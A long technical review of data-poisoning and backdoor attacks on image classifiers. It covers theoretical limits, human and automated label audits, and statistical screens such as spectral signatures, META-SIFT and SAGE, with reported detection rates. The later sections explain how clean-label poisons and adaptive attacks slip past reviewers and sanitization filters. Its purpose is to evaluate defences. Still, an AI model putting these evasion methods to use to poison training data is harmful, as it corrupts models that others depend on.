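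Blum and colleagues also proved that a deterministic learner whose attackable rate falls to zero for every rule and distribution must be very efficient on clean data, with an error rate that shrinks as fast as 1/n. But this efficiency does not guarantee that a learner resists attack. The support vector machine, a standard method that puts a flat boundary as far as possible from both groups of examples, is easy to attack even though it is about as efficient on clean data as a linear learner can be.

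### Flat boundaries

Linear classifiers, which separate classes with flat boundaries, are more relevant to image recognition than intervals because the last layer of an image network is a linear classifier. Blum and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions, no learner can make the attackable rate small for every linear rule and every distribution, no matter how much data it has.

The three-dimensional argument is easiest to picture on a globe. The true rule labels everything at or north of 30 degrees latitude positive, and all the genuine data lie exactly on the circle at that latitude. The attacker picks a target on this circle and draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the target. The attacker adds as many points from the second circle as there are genuine examples. The added points all lie south of the true boundary, so their correct label is negative.

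The learner receives two circles of points, one positive and one negative, with the target where they touch. The target is positive if the positive circle is genuine and the negative one was added by the attacker, and negative if it was the other way round. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so if they are equally likely, any learner gets the target wrong half the time. More data doesn't help, because it only adds points to the same two circles. This is true however the learner works, so a neural network would do no better.

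In that construction the genuine data lie on the boundary. If the data leave an empty strip around the boundary, called a margin, a learner can make the attackable rate small, but in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a support vector machine, this exponential growth occurs even if the attacker adds only one example. In the distribution that Blum and colleagues construct, the positive examples are spread thinly over half a sphere. In many dimensions, random points on a sphere are nearly all far from one another, so the target has no positive example close by. The attacker adds one correctly labelled negative example just across the boundary, closer to the target than any positive example, much as the frog was placed beside the airplane in feature space.

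They proved that, with a margin of 1/8, the support vector machine needs at least e^(k/128)/(768ε) examples in k dimensions to bring the average attackable rate down to ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. In that many dimensions, an attackable rate of 1% would take at least 3.4 billion examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. This bound is for an unfavourable distribution, and photographs may well need fewer examples.

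### A limit on the number of additions

Real attackers can rarely add unlimited data. Blum and colleagues showed that if an attacker can add at most t examples, roughly dt/ε training examples are enough to bring the attackable rate down to ε for any class of VC dimension d. Their method, which also has practical versions, trains separate classifiers on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. For some classes, no method can succeed with substantially fewer examples, but for others, including intervals, the number needed does not depend on t.

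If d = 10, t = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs 10 × 100 / 0.01 = 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With no attacker, it would need about d/ε, or 1,000, to reach an ordinary error rate of 1%. The 100 poisons are about 0.1% of the 100,000 examples, similar to the poison rate in several of the attacks on CIFAR-10. In general, the learner can guarantee an attackable rate of about d times the poison rate.

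An attacker who can also use wrong labels doesn't do much better. *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result for an adversary who can corrupt a fraction η of the training examples to cause a failure on one chosen input. The lowest achievable error is again of order dη. So for the hardest classes, forcing the attacker to use correct labels hardly protects a chosen input.

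Replacing training examples gives an attacker more power than adding them. Blum and colleagues describe work by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and others on attackers who swap training examples for other correctly labelled ones. If the learner already has a non-negligible chance of getting a particular input wrong, swapping about √n of the n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, can raise that chance to nearly 100%. For 50,000 examples, that is about 224 swaps.

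### When the attacker cannot choose the test input

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study a weaker attacker, the monotone adversary, which sees n random examples and adds any number of correctly labelled ones. The learner receives all the examples shuffled together. The test input is then a new random draw that the adversary can't choose or foresee, so the relevant measure is average error.

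Empirical risk minimisation holds up well against this adversary because a rule that fits the whole training set also fits the n random examples within it, and the usual guarantee applies to every rule that fits those n examples. The average error therefore stays within about (d/n) log(n/d), however many examples the adversary adds. The best possible error on clean data is about d/n, so the adversary can increase the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

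This guarantee covers the longest-gap learner, yet every input outside its training set could be attacked. In these models, correct labels limit how much an attacker can reduce average accuracy, at least for learners that minimise training error, but they do not protect a specific input the attacker targets.

More sophisticated learners can lose even their average accuracy. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which has nearly the best possible error on clean data, considers every way the class could label the training inputs and the new input together. It links any two labellings that differ on just one input, and gives each link a direction, which decides the prediction for that input. Each link pointing away from the true labelling marks an input the algorithm would get wrong if it were the new one. The algorithm chooses the directions so that few links point away from any labelling. It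 is accurate on average when all the inputs are random draws, because the new input is then equally likely to be any of them and is rarely one of the few the algorithm would get wrong.

Larsen and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail for a class of VC dimension 1. There are 2n genuine inputs, each with a twin that never occurs naturally. The true rule labels everything negative, and each of the other rules labels one input and its twin positive. On clean data, the all-negative labelling has one link for each distinct input in the sample and one for the new input. At most one of these links can point the wrong way, so the prediction is almost always right.

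The adversary adds the twin of every input in the sample, correctly labelled negative. A rule that labels one of those inputs positive now differs from the all-negative labelling on two inputs, so the two labellings are no longer linked. Only the new input's link is left, and with no other links to balance it against, the algorithm picks its direction at random and gets the new input wrong half the time. At least half of the genuine inputs are missing from the sample, so the average error is at least 1/4. Any rule in the class that fits the same data would be wrong on at most one of the 2n genuine inputs.

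If the adversary must choose its additions before seeing the sample, the algorithm keeps its normal guarantee. The harm comes from additions that depend on the data already there, and ordinary data preparation can create the same dependence. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) gives the examples of adding rotated copies of existing images and duplicating examples from a class that looks too small.

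Larsen and colleagues couldn't determine whether a better learner might avoid the logarithmic factor. Mehrotra's *Optimal Rates for Learning with Monotone Adversaries* answered this in August 2026. As Johny reports the result, the best error any learner can guarantee across all classes of VC dimension d is of order (d/n) log(en/d) when d is at least 2. Empirical risk minimisation already achieves this rate. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constants, the adversary raises the guaranteed error from about 0.01% to about 0.1%.

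### Learners that correct data cannot hurt

Mehrotra's rate describes the hardest classes, and the penalty doesn't apply to many others. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if adding correctly labelled examples can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong, so an adversary who adds such examples can't cause new mistakes. The shortest-interval learner is insertion-stable.

It is a special case of Closure, which labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data does so. Closure never labels a negative input positive. Adding correctly labelled examples can only eliminate rules, so Closure's positive region either stays the same or grows towards the true one. Closure is also accurate when the class is intersection-closed, meaning that the overlap of two rules' positive regions is itself the positive region of some rule. Intervals and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes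 have this property. For intersection-closed classes, Johny shows that Closure's average error is below (21d + 34)/n, however many examples the adversary adds. For intervals, this bound is 76/n, or 0.76% with 10,000 clean examples.

VC dimension alone doesn't determine whether a class incurs the logarithmic penalty. Mehrotra constructed a class of VC dimension 2 for which every learner incurs it. Johny compares this with the class of rules that label at most two inputs positive, which also has VC dimension 2. For that class, the learner can label as positive only the inputs it has already seen labeled positive. Any correctly labeled example the adversary adds either reveals another positive input or leaves the predictions unchanged, so it can't increase the learner's error.

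Insertion-stability also protects inputs that an attacker chooses to target. If adding correctly labeled data can't create new errors, the attackable rate equals the ordinary error rate, as Blum and colleagues had already shown for Closure on intersection-closed classes. But stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer is also insertion-stable.

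Johny lists as an open question whether linear classifiers have a learner that is both insertion-stable and as accurate as possible on clean data. The example of the two circles on the globe appears to rule out such a learner in two or more dimensions. The learner's attackable rate would fall to zero along with its error rate, and Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve that for every distribution.

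### Allowing the learner to abstain

A classifier that can decline to answer has another way to limit the damage. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) consider a stream of T inputs, some random and some inserted by an adversary. The learner either predicts a label for each input or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the adversary did not insert the input. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted.

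If the learner knows the distribution of the genuine inputs, it can limit its errors over T inputs to about d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. Edelman and Goel proved that without this knowledge, a learner can't avoid on the order of √T errors for some classes of VC dimension 1. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, each drawn from a different set of about √T inputs, and only one randomly chosen block is genuine. One input in each set is positive, but the learner can't know which until it appears. Until then, predicting "negative" is wrong with probability about 1/√T. Abstaining is an error if the block is genuine, which also has probability about 1/√T. Either choice therefore leads to about √T errors over the whole stream. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

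For linear classifiers in the plane, Edelman and Goel found a method that makes about T^(2/3) errors, again up to logarithms. That would be 10,000 errors in a million examples, or 1%, and the share falls as the stream gets longer. This is compatible with the proof that no learner can make the attackable rate small for such classifiers, because the new result counts total errors rather than attackable inputs. An attacker can still use thousands of examples to cause a failure on one chosen input, but if the learner labels those examples correctly or abstains on them, the attack adds only one error to the total.

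### What the theorems leave out

These guarantees don't transfer directly to deep networks. Most of the theorems concern two labels, and image networks usually have more. The argument for empirical risk minimisation still works whenever fitting the random examples ensures a low error rate, but fitting them can fail to ensure this when the number of possible labels is unlimited. For such general multiclass problems, Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner's average error must fall to zero as clean data accumulates.

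The theorems about correct additions also assume that the class contains a perfect rule. Blum and colleagues make this assumption because, without it, it's unclear what "clean-label" should mean. Real labels can be ambiguous, as with the scanned tobacco documents. For an adversary who may corrupt examples in any way, Chornomaz and colleagues show that without a perfect rule, the unavoidable error from poisoning rises from order dη to order √(dη), on top of the errors that the best rule makes anyway. With d = 10 and a poison rate of 0.1%, the increase is from about 1% to about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

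A bound such as (d/n) log(n/d) is also useful only when the training set is much larger than the VC dimension. A network that can fit any labelling of its training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the training set, so the bound doesn't usefully limit its error. The dog-and-fish experiment in *Poison Frogs!* still showed the same pattern, with chosen targets misclassified and average accuracy almost unchanged. The retrained layer had more weights than there were training images, so these theorems don't explain why average accuracy changed so little.

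## Do human reviewers and label-error software catch these examples?

In the theorems, the learner never identifies which examples the attacker added. In practice, a company could try to find them by having people or software check every example before training.

Zeng and colleagues tested how well people catch poisoned images. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each of 16 attacks, with 100 poisoned images in each set. They recruited 48 reviewers from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set, so each reviewer saw only one set. A web page showed reviewers an image with its label, and they had to decide whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

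| What the attack altered | Number of attacks | Poisons that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

Reviewers therefore caught 91.67% of the label-only poisons. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images by mistake.

When the labels were correct, the reviewers did barely better than chance. They flagged at most 14% of the poisons, compared with 9% of the clean images, and flagging a tenth of the images at random would have caught about 10% of the poisons. Removing every flagged image would cut the poison rate from 10% to about 1% in the label-only set, but only to about 9.5% in the image-only sets.

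Zeng and colleagues asked whether people could pick out a base set, the small set of examples that many defences assume is clean. A single poisoned image among 100 was enough to make one of the defences they tried fail. By that standard, reviewers who miss even a tenth of the poisons miss too many.

### Looking for 25 poisons in 50,000 images

Attackers can succeed with a poison rate far below 10%. Several of the attacks on image classifiers worked at about 0.05%, which is 25 poisons in a training set of 50,000. If reviewers were as accurate on this set as in the study, the numbers would be:

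- Poisons caught: at most 14% of 25, which is three or four.
- False alarms: 9.13% of 49,975 clean images, which is about 4,560.

Only about one in 1,300 flagged images would be a poison. If the company deleted every image the reviewers flagged, it would lose 9% of its data and still have at least 21 poisons, more than the 20 Checkerboard needed on CIFAR-10.

With 25 wrong labels instead, the reviewers would catch about 23, though these too would be mixed in with some 4,560 false alarms. If two people had to flag an image before the company removed it, and their mistakes were independent, false alarms would drop to about 420 and the pair would still catch 21 of the 25 wrong labels. But they would catch, on average, only half of one clean-label poison. In practice there would be more than 420 false alarms, because the mistakes wouldn't be independent. A blurry picture, for example, is hard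 for both reviewers.

The study's error rates may not hold when one image in 2,000 is poisoned, rather than one in ten. Reviewers who see poisons so rarely may become less suspicious and flag fewer images, both poisoned and clean.

### Larger images and warned reviewers

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues point out that people might do better at other resolutions or with other subjects. The reviewers also saw each image without the original for comparison. Only 15 of the 48 reviewers saw image-only attacks.

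A newer test removes some of these limits. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied training sets that a company enlarges with an image generator. Their attack plants the trigger in the generator's internal representation of an image, before the generator turns it into pixels. The researchers told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked which one was poisoned. The test used 200 groups from each of three image collections, two of them high-resolution. Participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing, and the result was about the same on all three collections.

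So larger images, a warning and a side-by-side comparison didn't help. But this was a single attack, tested by its designers, who had made the trigger hard to see. Xiang and colleagues say that the flaws in generated images help hide triggers, so the result may not apply to altered photographs.

Images generated for poisoning can be easier to label than real ones. In a test reported in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), annotators labeled 500 real CIFAR-10 images and 500 generated as starting material for poisons. They gave the intended label to 93% of the real images and 96.8% of the generated ones, so a label audit of the collection would have rejected more real images than generated ones.

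Slower inspection might work better. *SAGE* cites the study by Zeng and colleagues as a reason not to rely on quick visual screening, and calls for careful inspection of each example, which takes work in proportion to the number checked. It assumes that forensic experts can then tell poisoned images from clean ones. That is plausible if the pixels were altered, but not for selection-only poisoning, which leaves no tampering to find.

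### How label-error software works

Confident learning is a widely used way of finding wrong labels automatically, and the free program cleanlab implements it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure. It needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities, which it obtains and uses as follows:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and let it predict the labels in the fourth, then repeat until every image has a prediction. These predictions are called out-of-sample, because the model never trained on the image it is judging and so can't have memorised its label.
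2. For each class j, take all the images labelled j and average the probability that the model gives to j. This average is the threshold t_j.
3. Look for images with a different label whose probability for class j is at least t_j. Flag them as probably belonging to j. If an image passes several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.

Each class has its own threshold, t, to correct for the model being generally more confident about some classes than others. Suppose t is 0.85 for airplanes and 0.90 for frogs. If the model gives an image labelled "frog" a probability of 0.95 for airplane and 0.02 for frog, the image passes the airplane threshold but not the frog one, so the software flags it as a mislabelled airplane.

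This works fairly well on ordinary mistakes. When Northcutt and colleagues deliberately changed 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the main version of the method found 84% to 91% of the wrong ones, and 67% to 78% of its flags were correct. They also checked 500 of its flags on ImageNet and found that 58% were real problems, such as a wrong label, a picture of several things or two classes that overlap.

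The flags are less reliable when errors are rare. In the later audit of CIFAR-10's test images, only about a fifth of the flagged labels were wrong. Even so, by combining software with human checks in that audit, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets.

Label-error software also has difficulty with similar classes. In *VDC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran confident learning on photographs of ten dog breeds after making 40% of the labels wrong. The method found 62% or 91% of the wrong labels, depending on how the researchers chose them, but it also flagged 47% or 71% of the correct ones.

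### Why a clean-label poison usually passes

Label-error software would not flag a frog photograph labelled "frog" with a faint checkerboard over it, because the model's prediction would match the label. The model is trained on the other parts of the data, where it has learned from thousands of ordinary frogs, and this one still has a frog's shape and colours. Those parts probably also contain some of the other poisons, also labelled "frog", so the model may have learned to associate the checkerboard trigger with "frog" as well.

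A better model wouldn't help label-error software catch clean-label poisons. Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, confident learning finds exactly the examples whose given label differs from the true one. In a clean-label poison the two labels match, so a perfect version would flag none of them. Other label-error tools share this limit. Nearly all of the methods compared in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) score an example by how strongly a model's output disagrees with its label.

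The software could still catch some clean-label poisons by accident. If the company made its out-of-sample predictions with the network targeted by a feature-collision attack, the software might well flag the frog as an airplane. A model that had not learned the trigger might also misclassify Turner's poisons. Gradient matching doesn't require poisons to resemble another class, so there is less reason to expect a model's predictions to disagree with their labels.

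There appears to be no published test of confident learning on clean-label poison, so nobody knows how often these accidental detections would happen. The nearest evidence comes from dirty-label backdoors, in which images have both a trigger and a wrong label. Zhu and colleagues mixed such images with a roughly equal number that had ordinary wrong labels. Confident learning found 36% of the two kinds combined, compared with over 80% of the wrong labels in a test without triggers. The models had probably learned the trigger from other poisoned images and therefore predicted the wrong labels. If the labels were correct, the models' predictions would match them even more strongly.

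### AI models as reviewers

An AI model that processes images and text can check a label without training on the suspect data. VDC, a tool built by Zhu and colleagues, prompts such a model to describe the image and answer questions about the label. For an image labelled "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. VDC removes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label.

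Across six dirty-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, VDC caught 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 2.75% of the clean ones. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average before cleaning, and 1.6% after cleaning and retraining. On the dog breeds, VDC still caught 98.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 4.1% of the clean ones.

Zhu and colleagues say that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label attacks. If the AI model responds to a poisoned frog image as it would to an ordinary one, VDC will remove it no more often than any other frog image. In the example of 25 poisons among 50,000 images, VDC would remove fewer than one poison on average, along with about 1,370 clean images. VDC used models from 2023. Current models would make fewer mistakes, so they would accept correct labels more consistently, including those on the poisons. Detecting whether someone has tampered with a picture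 is a different task, and VDC's results don't show how well a model would do it.

### Honest mistakes and dirty-label attacks

Label audits are still useful for finding honest mistakes, and both people and AI models catch most dirty-label poisons. But a careful attacker can get even wrong labels past some audits.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, not images. FLIP picks and changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels so that the network trains much as it would on images containing the trigger. The network then classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Dey and Islam removed about 6% of the training images, which confident learning had flagged, and retrained the network. The attack still succeeded 51% of the time. A second version, which made the network classify dogs as cats, succeeded 67% of the time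 after a similar clean-up.

Their own label check did better with the same number of removals, leaving success rates of 0.2% for trucks and about 26% for dogs. It compares each image with the average image of every class, using features from a public network that never trained on the suspect labels. This independence was also important for a related check, which compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. That check did very well at finding the changed dog labels with the public network's features, but was almost no better than chance with features from the poisoned network.

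Dogs were harder to protect because some look like cats. For 265 of the dogs, at least half of the most similar training images were cats, so an attacker could relabel these dogs "cat" without the neighbour check flagging them. No truck had that large a share of deer among its most similar images. When the attacker knew about Dey and Islam's better check and chose dogs to get past it, the check found only 1.4% of the changed labels.

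Even an imperfect label audit makes an attacker's work harder because it pushes them toward correctly labelled images, on which a plain trigger hardly works. Checkerboard's pattern, which is easy to make, has since removed part of this advantage for defenders. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends label audits for dirty-label attacks and other methods for clean-label attacks, such as examining how a network represents its training images.

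## Can statistical screening find what label checks miss?

Unlike a label audit, statistical screening looks for training images that differ from the rest of their class. It usually compares them in feature space, where a pattern that is faint in the pixels can stand out. In principle, it could catch a poisoned frog image that is correctly labelled "frog".

### The direction of greatest variation

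Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a screen that works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take all the images with one label, record their positions in feature space, and subtract the average position.
3. Find the direction v in which these positions vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along v.
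5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected. Repeat for every label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose 5% of the images labelled "frog" contain a trigger, and the network places them 10 units from the other frogs. The other frogs have a variance of 1 in the trigger direction and 2 in a direction that reflects the background. The poisons raise the variance in the trigger direction to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75, so the trigger direction becomes v. Each poison scores about 90, and a typical clean frog scores about 1.

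If only 20 of 5,000 frog images (0.4%) contain the trigger, the variance in its direction rises to just 1.4. The variance is now largest in the background direction, so the screen removes frog images with unusual backgrounds. SPECTRE, a refinement of this screen, first estimates the natural variation and then rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In this example, the trigger direction would then have the largest variance again.

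Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of the class that is poisoned and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. The proof requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when ε is 5%, and about 39σ apart when it is 0.4%. The method can succeed at smaller distances, as in the first example, but rare poisons are harder to find.

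In CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The screen usually removed all or nearly all of them, and after retraining the trigger had almost no effect. The screen did not work when applied to raw pixels. According to the paper, the network amplifies the trigger because it is strong evidence for the label, but this explanation relies on the poisoned images having wrong labels. A clean-label poison labeled "frog" also shows a real frog, so the network may amplify the trigger less.

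According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), training draws images with the same trigger together because they share a feature that the rest of the class lacks. This explanation doesn't depend on wrong labels, so it could also apply to clean-label backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), provides some evidence that it does. In one of their tests of Turner's attack, the network classified only 41.9% of images with the trigger correctly. Spectral filtering and retraining raised this to 85.6%, about the same as for images without the trigger, while SPECTRE reached only 51.2%. Against a version of the attack without the adversarial pixel changes, spectral filtering raised accuracy from 52.1% to 71.9%.

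### Clusters, neighbours and early losses

Activation clustering also examines one label at a time. It divides the images into two groups by their features in the network's last layers, then flags the smaller group. This works if the poisons form their own group. But images of frogs might instead divide into those taken on leaves and those taken in water, and then the smaller group would be harmless. In Khaddaj's test of Turner's attack, activation clustering raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 41.9% to only 51.1%.

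Deep k-NN compares each training image's label with those of its k nearest neighbours in feature space and flags the image if its label differs from the most common one. This suits feature collision, which puts a correctly labelled frog among the airplanes in that space. The default k is the number of images per class (5,000 for CIFAR-10), so a small cluster of poisons can't outnumber the airplanes around it.

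Gradient matching doesn't need to move poisons into another class, so Deep k-NN should find fewer of them. *SAGE* tested this with 500 poisons in each CIFAR-10 training set and three limits on pixel changes. On average, Deep k-NN found 65 to 219 of the bullseye polytope poisons, but only 19 to 56 of the gradient-matching ones.

Early-loss scanning trains the network for about five passes through the data, then flags the images with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the network's prediction fits an image's label. The idea is that a network learns a simple trigger sooner than it learns what frogs look like. Targeted attacks have no trigger, so there is less reason to expect their poisons to have low losses.

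### How the screens compare on CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues tested whether these scores could pick out clean images. For each attack, they took the 100 images in the attacked class that a method rated least suspicious and counted how many were clean. The table gives the percentage that were clean and the percentage expected from choosing at random.

| Attack | Random choice | Spectral filtering | Early-loss scanning |
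|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus (clean-label backdoor) | 90 | 94.0 | 82.0 |
| Poison Frogs (clean-label, targeted) | 90 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| BadNets (dirty-label backdoor) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| Targeted label flipping | 83.3 | 82.7 | 69.0 |

Spectral filtering was better than chance against Narcissus and worse than chance against Poison Frogs, while early-loss scanning did the opposite. So a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't know which screen to trust. The gains were also small. Even the 94% result left six poisoned images among the 100 selected, compared with ten for a random choice.

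Another method for selecting clean images did far worse. It used the trained network to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then selected the training images closest to that reconstruction. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it selected were poisoned. The Narcissus trigger pushes images strongly towards one class, so the reconstruction of that class probably contained something like the trigger.

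Spectral filtering also did badly against Turner's attack in a larger comparison by Zeng and colleagues, selecting about 17 poisons where random choice would select ten. The two tests used the scores differently, which may explain the apparent conflict with Khaddaj's result. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the images with the highest scores, whereas Zeng and colleagues kept those with the lowest. The formula may also matter, because Tran squares the distance along v, but Zeng and colleagues describe the score as a simple product, which can be negative. Poisons far from the average in the negative direction would then get the lowest scores and look cleanest.

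### One bad image in the base set

Many other defences compare the training data with a base set of images assumed to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested one that looks for triggers in an image's frequency content, meaning how quickly its brightness changes from pixel to pixel. With 100 clean base images from CIFAR-10, it caught 99.95% of the BadNets poisons. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%.

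Other defences tolerated only slightly more poisoned data. One retrains a poisoned network to remove its backdoor. It normally reduced the attack's success rate to 12.6%, but with eight poisons among 1,000 base images, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time.

These tests used dirty-label attacks, but clean-label poisons are more likely to get into a base set because human reviewers miss most of them. A random sample of 100 training images has about a 10% chance of containing at least one poison if 0.1% of the training images are poisoned, and a 63% chance if 1% are.

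### Splitting the data to find a clean part

META-SIFT, which Zeng and colleagues developed in response, searches poisoned training data for a clean base set. It splits the data into two parts, trains a model on one, and measures the model's loss on the other. It then searches for the split that maximizes this loss.

If all the images with a trigger are in the second part, a model trained on the first part can't learn the trigger, so it should predict the labels of those images badly. If some of them are in the first part, the model can learn the trigger from those and predict the rest better. The loss on the second part should therefore be highest when the first part is clean. The method also requires the first part to contain at least half the data, on the assumption that most of the data is clean.

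Trying every possible division would take too long, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in the first part. A small second network calculates the weights from the images' losses, and training adjusts both networks together. The procedure runs five times, then scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. The images with the highest average weights in each class form the base set.

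In reported tests on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT selected 1,000 images for each of 12 attacks, three of which were clean-label (Turner's, Narcissus and Poison Frogs), and none of the selected images were poisoned. When META-SIFT chose the base set, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of BadNets poisons, compared with 89.3% when the base set was known to be clean.

META-SIFT does much better than the other screens, though it is less obvious why it works on clean-label poisons, because a model trained on clean images of frogs should usually recognise a frog with a faint pattern on it. Zeng and colleagues argue that any poisoning attack shifts the data away from its natural distribution and so raises the loss, but the shift may be small when the labels are correct. On a dataset of traffic signs, META-SIFT's precision against Narcissus stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. The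 12 attacks used to test it didn't include gradient matching.

META-SIFT finds some clean images, which is easier than finding all the poisons. *SAGE* used META-SIFT's ranking to look for poisons instead, but removing the 1,000 lowest-ranked images caught at most 105 of 500 poisons on average.

### Learning from two known poisons

*SAGE* describes a method of the same name that uses verified poisons as well as verified clean images. By default, it uses 22 images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons from the class the attacker used. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into a list of features, and the poisons can't affect this network because it never trains on the suspect data.

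SAGE scores each remaining image by comparing it with the 22 verified images. Each verified image gets a weight of exp(τs), where s is its similarity to the image being scored and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The score is the verified poisons' share of the total weight, and SAGE removes the image if the score is 0.5 or more.

For example, let τ be 10. A suspect frog has a similarity of 0.9 to the two verified poisons, 0.8 to the two clean frogs, and 0.2 to the other 18 images. Its score is about 0.73, so SAGE removes it. If the 0.9 and 0.8 were swapped, its score would be about 0.27 and SAGE would keep it. The clean frogs matter because without them, almost any frog would resemble the poisons more than it resembled the clean ships and trucks. When the verified clean images were spread unevenly across the classes, SAGE wrongly removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 images.

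The main tests on CIFAR-10 used three attacks, feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisons each. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every setting. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, which is at most 2% of the training set and a small loss for most purposes. Of the removed images, 35% to 51% were clean. After the removal, feature collision and bullseye polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time.

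The gradient-matching result calls for some caution. The networks were about 95% accurate before cleaning and between 88% and 91% accurate afterwards. This drop occurred with every defence in the comparison, including Deep k-NN, which had removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images. Removing so few images shouldn't have lowered accuracy that much. Something else about the retraining may have differed, and that difference may also have weakened the attack.

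SAGE was less successful on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons. This still reduced the bullseye polytope attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The backdoor tests also used 500 poisoned images, one-tenth of the attacker's class. In the three Wicked attacks, the attacker chooses which images in that class to put the trigger on. The table gives attack success rates in percent after cleaning and retraining.

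| Attack | No cleaning | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 93.8 | 56.1 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 93.8 | 76.1 |

Activation clustering almost eliminated Narcissus, though it reduced accuracy more than SAGE did, and it did not help against the Wicked attacks. SAGE helped against all four attacks but still left a backdoor that worked 46% of the time, which is a serious problem. A fourth method, FLARE, reduced all the success rates to about 10% or less, but removed so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

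SAGE's main difficulty is finding the first two poisons. At the 1% poison rate in these tests, an expert would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. With 25 poisons in 50,000 images, the expert would have to inspect about 4,000. The expert would also have to recognise the poisons on sight. The method therefore seems most useful to a company that has already found some poisons, for instance while investigating an incident.

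### Attackers who know the filter

Most of these tests used attacks that weren't designed to get past the screen. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attacks that were. They considered five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class, and let the attacker add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

The attacks used a different trick for each type of filter:

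- One filter removes examples that are far from their five nearest neighbours. The attacker puts many poisons in nearly the same place, so they are one another's neighbours.
- Another removes examples that are far from the average of their class. A few poisons barely move that average, so the attacker can work out in advance which positions the filter will allow, then look for the most harmful ones.
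- A third removes examples with a high loss after training. The attacker first chooses a set of bad model parameters, then looks for poisons that fit those parameters well. If the attack works, the trained model ends up close to them, and the poisons have low losses.

The best attack raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to about 24%, whichever of the five data filters the defender chose. For a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

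Filters can still be worth using. They defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so they do stop attackers who haven't planned for them. The new attacks also barely affected a classifier for handwritten ones and sevens. Earlier work had proved a limit on how much damage any attack could do against two of the filters on some datasets, including that one. The attacker in these experiments also knew the clean training data, the test data and the type of model. When the defender trained with a loss function the attacker didn't expect, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters didn't.

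A combination of filters might also be harder to evade. A filter based on neighbours misses poisons crowded into one place, but spectral signatures are designed to detect a tight group far from the rest of its class. Koh and colleagues ran their filters one at a time and did not include spectral signatures.

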